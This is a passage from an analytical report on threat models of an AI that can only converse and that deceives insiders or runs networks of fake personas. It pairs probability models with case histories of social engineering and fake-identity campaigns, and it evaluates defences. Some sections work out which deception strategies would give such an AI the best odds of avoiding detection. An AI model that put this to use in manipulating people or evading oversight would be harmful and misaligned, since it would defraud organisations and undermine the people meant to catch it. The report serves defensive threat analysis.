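Suppose that an AI approaches insiders one at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability s, leads to a report with probability q, and otherwise ends quietly, in which case the AI moves on to the next person. A report ends the campaign. Quiet endings change nothing, so the probability of a success before any report depends only on the other two outcomes:

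s / (s + q)

If s is 5% and q is 10%, the probability is one in three. On average the campaign is decided after six or seven approaches.

The one-in-three chance is an upper limit for an AI that approaches people in turn, because it assumes an endless supply of candidates. If only three people have the necessary authority, the probability that one of them complies before any of them reports is about 13%. If the plan requires three insiders in succession, and the AI can keep looking for each of them, the probability of recruiting all three is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. If the AI instead needs only one success among three companies that don't warn one another, its chance is 19 in 27, or about 70%. Sharing reports between the companies would remove much of this advantage.

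Doubling the number of approaches per day brings the first success or report sooner, but it doesn't change s / (s + q), the AI's chance of succeeding before it is reported. The AI can improve that chance only by choosing or persuading people better, or by making them less likely to report. If security staff ignore half of the reports, q falls to 5% and the AI's chance rises from one in three to one in two.

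Speed matters if the AI approaches many people at the same time. If it approaches 20 people before anyone can respond to a report, the chance that at least one complies is 64%, even though the chance of at least one report is 88%. The estimate of one in three is fair only if the organisation can act on the first report before the next person complies. The AI's chance of success also falls if the damage can be reversed. For example, if the organisation has an even chance of noticing a fraudulent payment while the bank can still recall it, one in three drops to one in six.

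Requiring several people to approve a payment makes s much smaller. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled large numbers of AI attackers trying to get through layers of computer security, and the same mathematics can describe human checks. If each of n checks fails with probability p, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p<sup>n</sup>. The probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

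1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

If each check fails one time in ten, adding one check offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, and adding six offsets a millionfold increase. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can offset exponential growth in attacks.

That is less reassuring for an office than for a computer network. If each check fails 43% of the time, a value Lohn uses for weak defences, it takes 17 more checks to offset a million times as many attempts. No company will ask 17 more people to approve an invoice. As with the three officials in the previous section, the checks must also be independent. A few strict checks would be more practical, such as calling the supposed sender on a number the company already has.

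Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure and so eventually break every check. But each attempt gives the defenders a chance to detect the attack. With 15 checks that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, the probability that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is under 5%. This result assumes that defenders who detect an attack repair everything the attacker has broken. If an employee reported an approach to a colleague who did nothing, the report would not count as a detection.

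### Personas that share traces

Suppose a platform has a 2% chance of detecting any given persona in any month. If the personas share no traces, each one survives six months with probability 0.98<sup>6</sup>, so about 886 out of 1,000 would still be running on average. Replacing the losses would take about 20 new personas a month.

Now suppose that the personas are linked in groups of 50, perhaps because the operator created each group in the same way, and that detecting one member exposes the whole group. A group survives only if all 50 members escape detection in all six months, which has a probability of 0.98<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.002. On average, about two of the 1,000 personas survive, even though each is as convincing as before.

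The table gives the average number that survive six months out of 1,000.

| Monthly chance of detecting a persona | No linkage | Linked in groups of 5 | Linked in groups of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 988 | 942 | 548 |
| 2% | 886 | 545 | 2 |
| 10% | 531 | 42 | 0 |

An operator whose personas are linked in groups of 50 does worse at a 2% detection rate than an operator with unlinked personas does at 10%. Investigators can therefore do more by tracing connections from the accounts they catch than by getting somewhat better at catching individual accounts.

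In practice, detecting one persona rarely exposes all the other 49 in its group. If it exposes each of them with a probability of 10%, and those exposures lead investigators to no others, about 490 of the 1,000 personas remain undetected. Varying the personas' styles and schedules doesn't remove the link created by their shared purpose. Personas that write to the ministry about a labelling rule must all argue for the same outcome at about the same time, and anyone who reads the comments together can see this.

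### Where the ranking flips

With these numbers, unlinked personas are safer than the insider campaign. Each persona has an 89% chance of lasting six months, while the insider campaign has a one in three chance of succeeding before someone reports it. If the campaign depends on a linked group remaining intact for six months, the chance falls to 34% for nine personas and 30% for ten, so the group is safer only up to nine members. A plan that needs three insiders has a 1 in 27 chance of succeeding, and a linked group is safer than that plan up to 27 members.

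The length of a campaign can also reverse the ranking. A linked group of 50 has a 36% chance of surviving one month, slightly better than the insider campaign's chance of success, but almost no chance of surviving six. Persona campaigns are therefore much better suited to influencing a short public consultation than to slowly changing what a community believes. The insider strategy depends less on duration and more on what people do when they become suspicious. If only one approach in 200 led to a report that someone acted on, and s remained 5%, the AI's chance of success would be 91%, higher than an unlinked persona's chance of surviving six months.

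These comparisons favour the personas in one respect, because the insider figure is the probability that the plan works, while the persona figure is only the probability that nobody has removed them. Personas that survive may still persuade no one. If an undetected campaign had a 20% chance of changing the ministry's decision, its overall chance could not exceed 20% however well the personas hid, and the AI would do better to approach insiders, with a one in three chance of success.

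## Case histories of a few well-placed people deceived

Five well-documented cases from 2020 to 2026 show, step by step, what attackers achieved by talking to people and what they had to do by other means. The targets worked for a social network, an engineering firm, two free software projects and a cryptocurrency exchange. No one has a reliable figure for how often approaches to well-placed insiders succeed, and one can't be worked out from case histories.

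### Twitter, July 2020

On 15 July 2020 a 17-year-old and his accomplices telephoned Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency companies. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of the cryptocurrency companies, investigated, and Cooley (2020) summarises its findings in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*. The callers claimed to work in Twitter's IT department and persuaded four employees to give them their login details. Some of those employees also confirmed the extra login step that should have kept strangers out.

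Some of the employees they called first couldn't change accounts. Twitter explained in *An update on our security incident* (2020) that the callers used the first employees' access to learn how its support processes worked, and then called employees who did have the account tools. Herley's models assume that an attacker can't tell in advance which people are worth approaching, but these callers got that information through their first victims. With the tools, the group targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of 7.

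The takeover was complete within 24 hours, according to *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* (2020), the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary of the same investigation. The attack seems to have required mainly the callers' time. DFS said the case showed what "even unsophisticated cybercriminals" can do (quoted in The Washington Times, 2020).

The group used the famous accounts to ask the public for bitcoin and collected over $118,000, although four cryptocurrency companies quickly blocked their customers from sending more. The access could have been used for far more serious purposes. DFS worried most about an election, since 71% of Americans on Twitter used it as a source of news.

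Twitter noticed the fraud the same day because the callers carried it out through public posts from some of the most closely watched accounts in the world. The company temporarily stopped many accounts from posting or changing passwords. Twitter would probably have taken longer to notice if the callers had only read private messages.

The case passes the three tests as worded, because all contact was remote, the group needed little or no money, and no malware was involved. But once the employees had given up their login details, the callers operated Twitter's tools themselves, which counts as breaking into a computer if the definition of an informational-only AI is read strictly. Under that reading, the AI would have had to persuade a support employee to change the accounts for it, which is a more suspicious request.

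### Arup, January 2024

Arup is a design and engineering firm headquartered in London. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. The South China Morning Post reported that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

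*Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million* (Gangcuangco) quotes a Hong Kong police officer who told reporters that everyone else the victim saw in the meeting was fake. The criminals had made the fakes from publicly available video and sound recordings, according to police statements in Business Insider India, so their raw material was free. The police have not estimated the other costs, but somebody had to prepare the meeting and control five bank accounts.

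The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reported. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The transfers averaged about US$1.7 million. If they were similar in size, checking with head office after the first one would have saved more than nine-tenths of the money.

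Of the five cases, Arup's is the closest precedent for an AI that can only converse. The criminals made contact remotely and apparently did not need a large budget, and an employee used his own authority to send the money. Arup told Fortune that nobody had compromised its internal systems. An AI would still have had to find people with bank accounts to receive the money, which Herley thinks is the obstacle that limits this kind of theft.

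### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, free software for compressing files, as an unpaid hobby. His position mattered to many people because, on several popular versions of Linux, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely also loaded part of XZ Utils. Someone who could hide code in that part could take control of those servers.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack through public emails and code changes. A user going by Jia Tan sent a first, harmless improvement in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. Between April and June 2022, two other users, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained repeatedly that Collin, the project's maintainer, was too slow, and urged him to share or give up control. Collin replied that his health limited what he could do on an unpaid project, and that Tan might take a larger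 role.

By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. A co-maintainer's changes did not need anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever held the right key.

The attackers relied on two years of competent programming rather than money. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* (2024) credits the Tan account with more than 500 contributions to several projects. That is a lot of work for a human team, but it is the kind of work that AI reduces most, so repeating the attack would take much less effort than its length suggests.

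Other identities then pressed Linux distributors to adopt the new version. A contributor to Debian, one of the largest distributions, objected to an outsider making such a large update and asked whether the regular maintainer was still active. One of the apparently fake identities dismissed this as a distraction, and Debian adopted the version within a day.

On 28 March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, privately warned the distributors about the backdoor, and the next day he made it public. He had found it while looking into something else, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. By then it had been in circulation for 34 days and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. It did much less damage than it could have.

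In late February, a programmer tidying up a different component of Linux also threatened the plan by chance, proposing a change that would have cut off the backdoor's route into the login program. Cox reports speculation that this made the attacker hurry. A deception that takes years is exposed to many such accidents, including changes by people who don't know it exists.

All contact was remote, and there is no sign that the operation needed money up front. The result of the malware test is mixed. Collin was deceived into handing over control of the project, but the harm was to come from a malicious program, and using it would have meant breaking into other people's computers. An informational-only AI could have won Collin's trust, but by definition it could not have used the backdoor.

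### Axios, March 2026

Axios is a free software library that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. The Hacker News put its downloads at nearly 100 million a week. Other published figures differ, and none of these figures is a count of users, because automated systems download the library repeatedly. Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, could publish new versions to npm, the registry where developers get such libraries.

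*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length from Saayman's account of the attack, which began about two weeks before 31 March 2026. The attackers, whom The Hacker News identifies as a North Korean group, impersonated the founder of a real company. They invited Saayman to an online workspace in the company's name, with what he presumed were fake profiles of its staff and of other software maintainers. He then joined a video meeting that appeared to include several people, and during it he installed a program he took to be part of the meeting software. The program was malware, and the attackers used it to steal his npm login.

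They published the first malicious version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Outsiders noticed at about 01:00. Users posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. At 01:38 another contributor pointed out the deletions and contacted npm directly. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared. In that time, any system that automatically installed the latest version would have installed malware with it.

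The attackers had to prepare the imitation of the company and staff the meeting, but they could reuse that work on many targets. The Hacker News reported that at least six other maintainers of widely used JavaScript software have described similar approaches. One of them, Pelle Wessman, twice refused to run what the attackers asked him to, and they then deleted the conversation and disappeared. After Jean Burellier declined to install an update and suggested another time for the call, the attackers removed him from the workspace.

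Refusing an approach does not warn other maintainers about it. The accounts of the maintainers who refused came together publicly only after the attack on Axios. If some of the approaches took place before 31 March, a prompt warning might have reached Saayman in time.

The Axios case passes the test about remote contact and probably the one about money, since a workspace and a video meeting are cheap. It fails the test about malware. The attackers used stolen access to publish the malicious versions themselves, so Saayman never decided to publish them.

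### Drift, April 2026

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain where people trade cryptocurrency derivatives without a central broker. Any two members of its five-person Security Council could authorise a change to its settings, so an attacker who obtained two signatures could reach hundreds of millions of dollars of other people's money.

In autumn 2025, people presenting themselves as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a major cryptocurrency conference, according to Drift's own statement, reported by The Hacker News (2026). Over six months they met specific contributors in person at events in several countries. They held working sessions, asked well-informed questions and deposited more than $1 million of their own funds on the exchange. Drift attributed the operation to North Korea but said the people its contributors had met were intermediaries, not North Koreans.

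A signature on a Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a legitimate feature lets it stay valid indefinitely so that the transaction can go ahead later. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) describes how the attackers induced council members in the last week of March to sign transactions that looked routine but contained hidden authority over the exchange.

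On 1 April the attackers used those signatures to take control. They had invented a currency and propped up its price by trading it with themselves, and they now made Drift accept it as collateral. They then withdrew about $285 million in 31 transactions over roughly 12 minutes. At least 20 other cryptocurrency projects reported disruption or losses, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026).

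Garcia (2026) reported in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* that Drift found out quickly and announced the attack the same day. By then the attackers had moved most of the money beyond Drift's reach. The friendly trading firm became the main suspect only afterwards, when investigators went through devices and messages. The firm had deleted its chats during the theft.

Drift fails two of the tests outright, because the attackers used a good deal of money and people who could act physically. They may have been able to recover their deposit, since depositors can usually withdraw, but an AI that started with no money could not have made it. The attackers spent only a few thousand dollars on making the invented currency look real.

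The evidence about malware is mixed. In April, Drift suspected that malicious code had infected the devices of at least two contributors, and Crowell & Moring treat this as the first stage of the attack. *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul*, a trade report on the forensic findings Drift published in June, attributes the signatures to social engineering and rules out both a flaw in the exchange's code and stolen recovery phrases. That leaves open what the signers saw on their screens. The head of the security firm Cyvers told DL News that attackers typically get such approvals through convincing messages or interfaces. If malware changed what the signers saw, conversation alone did not deceive them.

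### Several personas around one target

In four of the five cases, the target dealt with a group in which most or all members were not who they claimed to be. Arup's employee saw a meeting of colleagues. Saayman saw a founder, a staff and some fellow maintainers. Drift's contributors met a trading firm. Collin heard from a helpful volunteer and from impatient users who seemed unconnected to the volunteer. In the fifth case, the Twitter callers appear to have claimed only one identity, the IT department.

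These attackers used mass impersonation on a very small scale. The personas vouch for one another, as the fake commenters at the ministry do, but three or four may be enough to deceive an insider. At the previous section's illustrative rate of $1.50 per persona per month, running four personas for the 29 months between Tan's first contribution and Freund's announcement would cost $174. The programming would probably raise the total many times over.

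A small number of personas also leaves few traces that could link them. Those around XZ Utils did leave some, though. Securelist noticed that their messages contained similar spelling and grammar mistakes and came from free email accounts with similar names, and Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the addresses had never appeared anywhere else. Traces like these can expose a large network on a platform that employs people to look for them. Nobody was looking on the volunteer project's mailing list, and investigators found these signs only after Freund had found the backdoor.

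The extra personas' contribution is harder to judge. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports the common view that the accounts that bullied Collin were fakes created for the purpose, but it also notes that such criticism is not unusual in free software. Securelist takes seriously the possibility that the complaints were a coincidence, and even that Tan was a genuine contributor whom someone manipulated in early 2024. Collin had already written on 19 May 2022, before the harshest messages arrived, that Tan might take a bigger role, so Tan's months of useful work may have influenced him more than the pressure did.

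The attackers in the Drift case also relied mainly on being useful, bringing business, capital and competent questions. This somewhat supports the argument, made in the scenarios about trusted AI advisers, that a record of being helpful is the best preparation for a single deception. It also shows that an outsider can build such a record, though doing so took six months at Drift and over a year at XZ Utils.

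### What an AI that can only converse would have lacked

| Case | First contact to main harmful act | All contact remote? | No money needed up front? | Deceived person, not malware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | About a day | Yes | Apparently | Yes, but the attackers then logged in themselves |
| Arup | One to two weeks | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| XZ Utils | 28 months | Yes | Apparently | For the handover of control, not for the backdoor |
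| Axios | About two weeks | Yes | Probably | No |
| Drift | About six months | No | No | Uncertain |

In one case, therefore, conversation alone was enough to move $25.6 million. The Drift attackers took about 11 times as much, but they needed intermediaries, capital and possibly malware. This comparison doesn't establish a general rule, because the cases are famous partly for the large sums involved. A later section covers what ordinary frauds of this kind cost their victims.

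A failed test shows what the attackers used, not necessarily what they needed. The Axios attackers may have chosen malware because it was easier than persuading Saayman to publish a harmful version himself without recognising it as harmful. He knew the code well and could have asked about every line. Such expertise is an obstacle for a system that can't break into computers and so can't use malware to get around it.

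Arup's employee had no such advantage, because a payment looks the same whether the reason for it is true or false. Conversation is likely to work best on people whose authority consists of simple, routine acts, such as sending money, resetting a password or signing a document, where only the story behind the act is false. The council members at Drift fell between these two cases. They could have found evidence of the fraud in their transactions, but only by decoding them.

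Of the resources the AI lacks, people who can appear in person, like those in the Drift case, are the easiest to replace, provided that it has money. It could pay people to attend conferences, as the North Korean operators evidently did, but anyone it hired might reveal what they knew. North Korea has also placed remote workers in foreign companies under false identities, a scheme covered with the mass campaigns in the next section.

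Money would have been harder to do without. The $1 million deposit put the visitors' own property at risk and gave Drift a commercial reason to be helpful, which talk alone could not have done. An AI with no funds would have needed another way to be valuable, and the XZ Utils case suggests that free labour might be one, since Tan offered it to a tired volunteer. A conversational system could offer the same to almost anybody short of help, with no budget beyond its own running costs.

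### Call-back checks

A call-back check means contacting the supposed sender through a number or address the recipient already has, not one that came with the request. It takes a few minutes and requires no new technology. After impostors used DFS's name in January 2026, the regulator advised companies to verify unexpected requests by contacting it directly, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues cybersecurity threat alert regarding email scam targeting NYDFS regulated entities* (2026).

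Arup's employee exposed the fraud with a check of this kind, but only after the last payment. Until then, the employee had probably accepted the video meeting as a substitute. Seeing and hearing several colleagues would once have been good evidence that a request was genuine, and it may have settled the doubts the first message had raised. Calling the finance director's known number before the first transfer would very likely have stopped the fraud. At Twitter, employees could have hung up and called the IT department themselves.

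Help desks face a similar problem when callers pose as employees. According to Big I New York's *DFS Cybersecurity Alert* (2024), DFS warned in September 2024 of impostors who disguised their voices and used personal details from the internet to get passwords reset. A familiar voice no longer proves who is calling, so staff need to call the employee back or use another check that doesn't rely on recognizing the caller.

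Call-backs expose a false persona only when it copies a real person. The real chief financial officer can deny having sent a message, as can the real founder whom the Axios attackers imitated. Jia Tan was apparently invented, so there was no real person to contradict him. The intermediaries who visited Drift had employment histories and professional contacts built to survive scrutiny, and a call to their firm would have reached it without exposing them. An organisation has to guard against invented people by limiting what a trusted newcomer can do alone.

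### Two-person approval

Two-person approval, which requires a second person's consent for any important act, would have made Tan's work harder, because as co-maintainer he could add code without review. But it might not have stopped him. In June 2023 Hans Jansen, apparently another fake persona, submitted a change that later helped the backdoor work. Collin reworked the code and Tan accepted it, so two maintainers had handled it, but one was the attacker. Tan then hid the main part of the backdoor among test files that people don't normally read.

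The rule would probably have been more effective for Axios. The attackers controlled one maintainer's computer, and if npm had required a second maintainer to approve each new version, they would have had to deceive or infect that person too. The attack began to fail when a second contributor, acting independently, bypassed the compromised account and contacted npm directly.

This safeguard depends on the second approver's independence. A second approver at Arup who had joined the same video meeting would have seen the same fake colleagues and might well have signed. One who had only the payment request, and had to find out the reason for it personally, would have been a real obstacle to the fraud. Crowell & Moring similarly advise that approvers should have complete and independently verified information about what they are authorising.

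Drift required more than one person to act, but any two of its five council members were enough. Suppose that attackers have a 20% chance of deceiving each member, independently of the others. The table compares several possible rules under that assumption.

| Who must approve | Chance that attackers obtain approval |
|---|---|
| One named person | 20% |
| Two named people | 4% |
| Any two of five | 26% |
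| Any three of five | 6% |
| Any four of seven | 3% |

With these numbers, a rule of two out of five is easier to defeat than a single approver, because the attackers can succeed by deceiving any of ten pairs. The rule is stronger than a single approver only if the chance of deceiving each member is below about 13%. Raising the threshold to three out of five or four out of seven, as Crowell & Moring suggest, helps a great deal.

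The calculation leaves out the risk of being reported, which helps the defenders. It also assumes that the members judge independently, but people who have met the same agreeable traders at the same conferences will tend to trust them together.

### Time delays

A delay is a fixed wait between approving an action and executing it, during which anyone who notices a problem can cancel the action. On 27 March, five days before the theft, Drift moved to a new Security Council arrangement with no delay. TRM Labs regards the removal of the delay and the deception of the signers as the two critical weaknesses. Gizmodo (2026) describes the change as the loss of a waiting period that might have triggered an alert.

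The number of signatures required may not have changed. Security Affairs' *North Korea–linked hackers drain $285M from Drift in sophisticated attack* reports that the attackers already had approvals from two of five members on 23 March. They seem to have lost those approvals in the reorganisation, because they obtained two more under the new arrangement by 30 March. Replacing the people who held the keys therefore set the attackers back by a few days at most. Keeping a delay would have given them a problem that more persuasion could not solve.

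Crowell & Moring propose a wait of 24, 48 or 72 hours for major financial or administrative acts. The Drift attackers emptied the exchange in 12 minutes, so even the shortest wait would have given defenders 120 times as long to react. The transfer of control would have been visible on a public blockchain during the wait, but the delay would only have postponed the loss unless somebody saw the transfer, understood it and had the authority to cancel it.

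XZ Utils shows how long a wait may need to be. The backdoor circulated for more than a month before Freund noticed it, so a three-day hold would not have helped. Distributors did help by trying out new versions in test editions first, a much longer delay that they had adopted for other reasons. The malicious versions of Axios lasted only three hours because outsiders recognised them almost at once, so a developer whose systems waited a day before accepting any new version would have avoided them.

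Delay also helps the person being deceived. The developer Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, admits that when he is about to be late for a meeting he agrees to whatever prompt appears on his computer. Time pressure keeps people from reconsidering or getting a second opinion, which Arup's employee did a week too late. When Burellier improvised a delay by suggesting they hold the call another day, the attackers gave up on him rather than wait.

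## Case histories of mass fake identities

People have created fake identities in bulk for different reasons. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, used thousands of them to try to change what Americans thought. US marketing firms sent a regulator millions of comments in other people's names so that a decision would appear to have public support. Chinese recruiters have used false identities to find useful insiders, and North Korean programmers have used them to become insiders. Both groups use large numbers of identities mainly to find the few people or companies that will respond.

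### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was based in St Petersburg and ran influence campaigns from at least 2013, according to a 2019 report by the US Senate Intelligence Committee. By 2015 it employed about 400 people, who worked 12-hour shifts. One employee had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments per shift. Each worker had a target of six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts, according to documents that hackers leaked in 2014.

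By July 2016 more than 80 employees of the Internet Research Agency were working on its campaign aimed at the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. The agency belonged to a wider operation, Project Lakhta, which spent about $12 million that year, according to an FBI agent in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018). That sum also paid for campaigns in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, so the American campaign cost less. The agency spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements over two years, and in the first half of 2018 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram made up less than 1% of the project's budget.

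Twitter (2018) linked 3,841 accounts to the agency, though it later decided that 228 accounts it had tied to Russia were probably Venezuelan. Facebook found 470. Most of the personas' posts were harmless. One Christian-themed page gained over 216,000 followers with mainly religious posts, and the staff occasionally added an attack on a candidate. Personas also organised rallies, and the agency paid one activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes. The indictment doesn't allege that any American knowingly took part.

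The agency was a poorly kept secret. The press named its funder in 2014, after the leak, and in 2015 a former employee described her work to The New York Times Magazine. Even at the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, a secret kept by 400 people would have less than a one in five chance of exposure within two years. His estimates look low for a large office with disgruntled staff, though one case can't refute them.

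The agency nevertheless expanded its American work after the 2014 leak and was still posting after the 2016 election. Newspaper readers who knew about the agency could not tell which accounts belonged to it, and the platforms publicly identified the accounts only in 2017. In September of that year, one employee wrote that the FBI had "busted our activity". A leak about an organisation is therefore a separate risk from the discovery of its personas, which in this case came about three years later.

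### Whether the Russian posts changed opinions or votes

The best evidence on the campaign's effect comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts, about 1.2 billion, from every account these people followed, and picked out those that originated with the agency. This let them check whether the views of people with more of the agency's posts in their feeds had changed differently from the views of people with fewer.

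The agency's posts were concentrated in a few people's feeds. About 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations, but the typical respondent had none from the agency. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of its posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

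Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their general ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size researchers usually consider small. They also detected no relationship with votes. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's share by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

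The election was close enough for the upper end of that interval to matter. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by about 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.77, and he would have lost the presidency without these three states. Eady and colleagues compare their result with the Wisconsin margin, which they wrongly call his narrowest. Their study makes a large effect on votes very unlikely but can't exclude one as small as these margins. It also gives no reason to believe there was such an effect, since most of the posts reached people who already favoured Trump.

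The study has other limits:

- It covers Twitter only, so it can't exclude an effect through Facebook or Instagram, or through the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and released.
- The researchers knew which posts were in people's feeds but not which ones people read.
- Nobody assigned the posts at random. People who followed accounts that shared the agency's material may have differed from others in ways that also affected how their views changed.
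- One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so estimates based on the number of posts depend heavily on a handful of respondents. A simpler comparison between people with at least one post and people with none gave much the same result.
- An average can hide an effect on a small group. The agency aimed more of its material at Black Americans than at anyone else, and some of that material discouraged them from voting.

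Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. Their survey didn't measure this. If they are right, the agency gained more from being exposed than from its posts, which is unusual among the cases in this section and the last.

The agency gained little from having thousands of personas. About 1% of its Twitter accounts, or fewer than 40, produced 89% of the posts that reached respondents' feeds. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came from ordinary users retweeting the posts to their followers. An AI could easily run ten times as many accounts, but most of them might matter as little as most of the agency's did. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of the campaign's weakness to slow and expensive human labour. Judging by these figures, a shortage of personas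 whose posts real people wanted to share seems to have been at least as important. AI might help by testing many more personas, though a great number would fail.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster access. The FCC received over 22 million public comments on the proposal. New York's attorney general investigated and found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

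Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents per comment. The group hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters by offering prizes, but nearly all the firms made up the responses instead, according to the attorney general's report, quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The firms attached the comments to real people's names, some taken from older marketing lists and some from a data breach. One firm, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

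Most of the other fakes supported the existing rules. A college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. He used ordinary software, years before anyone could have used a conversational AI to do it. Submitting comments under invented names therefore already cost almost nothing.

The fake comments probably didn't change the decision. The FCC's chairman had opposed the rules since 2015 and proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived. The commissioners approved it three to two, along party lines. The fakes on each side also nearly cancelled out. Ryan Singel of Stanford University examined about 800,000 comments with unique wording and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal, so the FCC did not follow the most credible evidence of public opinion it had. The attorney general's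 report says that many of the industry's comments provided "cover" for the repeal, which would have made the decision easier to defend without causing it.

Discovering the fraud before the decision didn't help either. By November 2017, when New York's attorney general complained publicly to the FCC, many people had found fake comments in their own names. The FCC still voted on schedule in December, and the full investigation took until May 2021. In the invented example of the ministry and the labelling rule, officials who learn of the fraud in time discount the comments, but the FCC case suggests that this depends on whether the officials want to know about the fraud.

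Three of the marketing firms settled in 2021 for $4.4 million, and three more settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000, but the settlements did not affect the repeal.

Schneier on Security (2021) argued that investigators caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI could produce comments that seem genuine. AI would certainly remove the repeated wording that first made people suspicious, but real people could still deny having written to the FCC. If the agency had tried to contact the people named on 200 randomly chosen comments, about 160 of those comments would have been fakes, however well written. This applies the call-back check from the previous section to a sample. The check also works against invented people if the agency treats an address where nobody can be found as a warning sign.

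### Recruiters on LinkedIn

In April 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had been used to approach at least 10,000 British people on LinkedIn over five years. In October 2023 its director general said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. On 18 November 2025 MI5 warned members of both houses of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles that it said were being used to recruit for Chinese intelligence. The government said that such approaches also reached economists, consultants and think tank employees. China denied the accusation.

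Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many profiles or staff produced these approaches, or how many people gave away anything useful. Court cases give some idea of how the method works. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence. He had advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He then focused on people who had money problems or were unhappy at work, and paid some of them to write reports.

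Yeo's applicants showed him which of them were worth pursuing, with almost no work on his part. His fake firm screened people for willingness, like the Nigerian story in Herley's paper, but it also screened them for access.

The case of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, shows what happens after the screening. A supposed recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in February 2017. He flew to Shanghai twice in the following months, accepted $25,000 and passed on secrets. Customs officers found $16,500 in undeclared cash on him when he returned from one of the trips. In 2019 a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The persona was used only for the introduction. Money and meetings then persuaded Mallory, who by that point understood whom he was dealing with, so this was inducement more than deception. Yeo also moved to the Washington area to meet people.

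An AI could do almost all of the screening, which consists of writing to many people and reading their replies. The risk of being reported is low at this stage, because unwanted messages from recruiters are common and few people tell a security officer about them. But everyone who received a message can recognise the profile later, so when MI5 named two profiles, it in effect asked thousands of people to check their old messages.

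### North Korean IT workers

North Korea has placed thousands of programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. The workers do the jobs and pass most of their pay to the North Korean government. An indictment of 14 North Koreans in December 2024 accused two companies, which together employed at least 130 such workers, of earning at least $88 million over about six years. That would be roughly $110,000 per worker per year.

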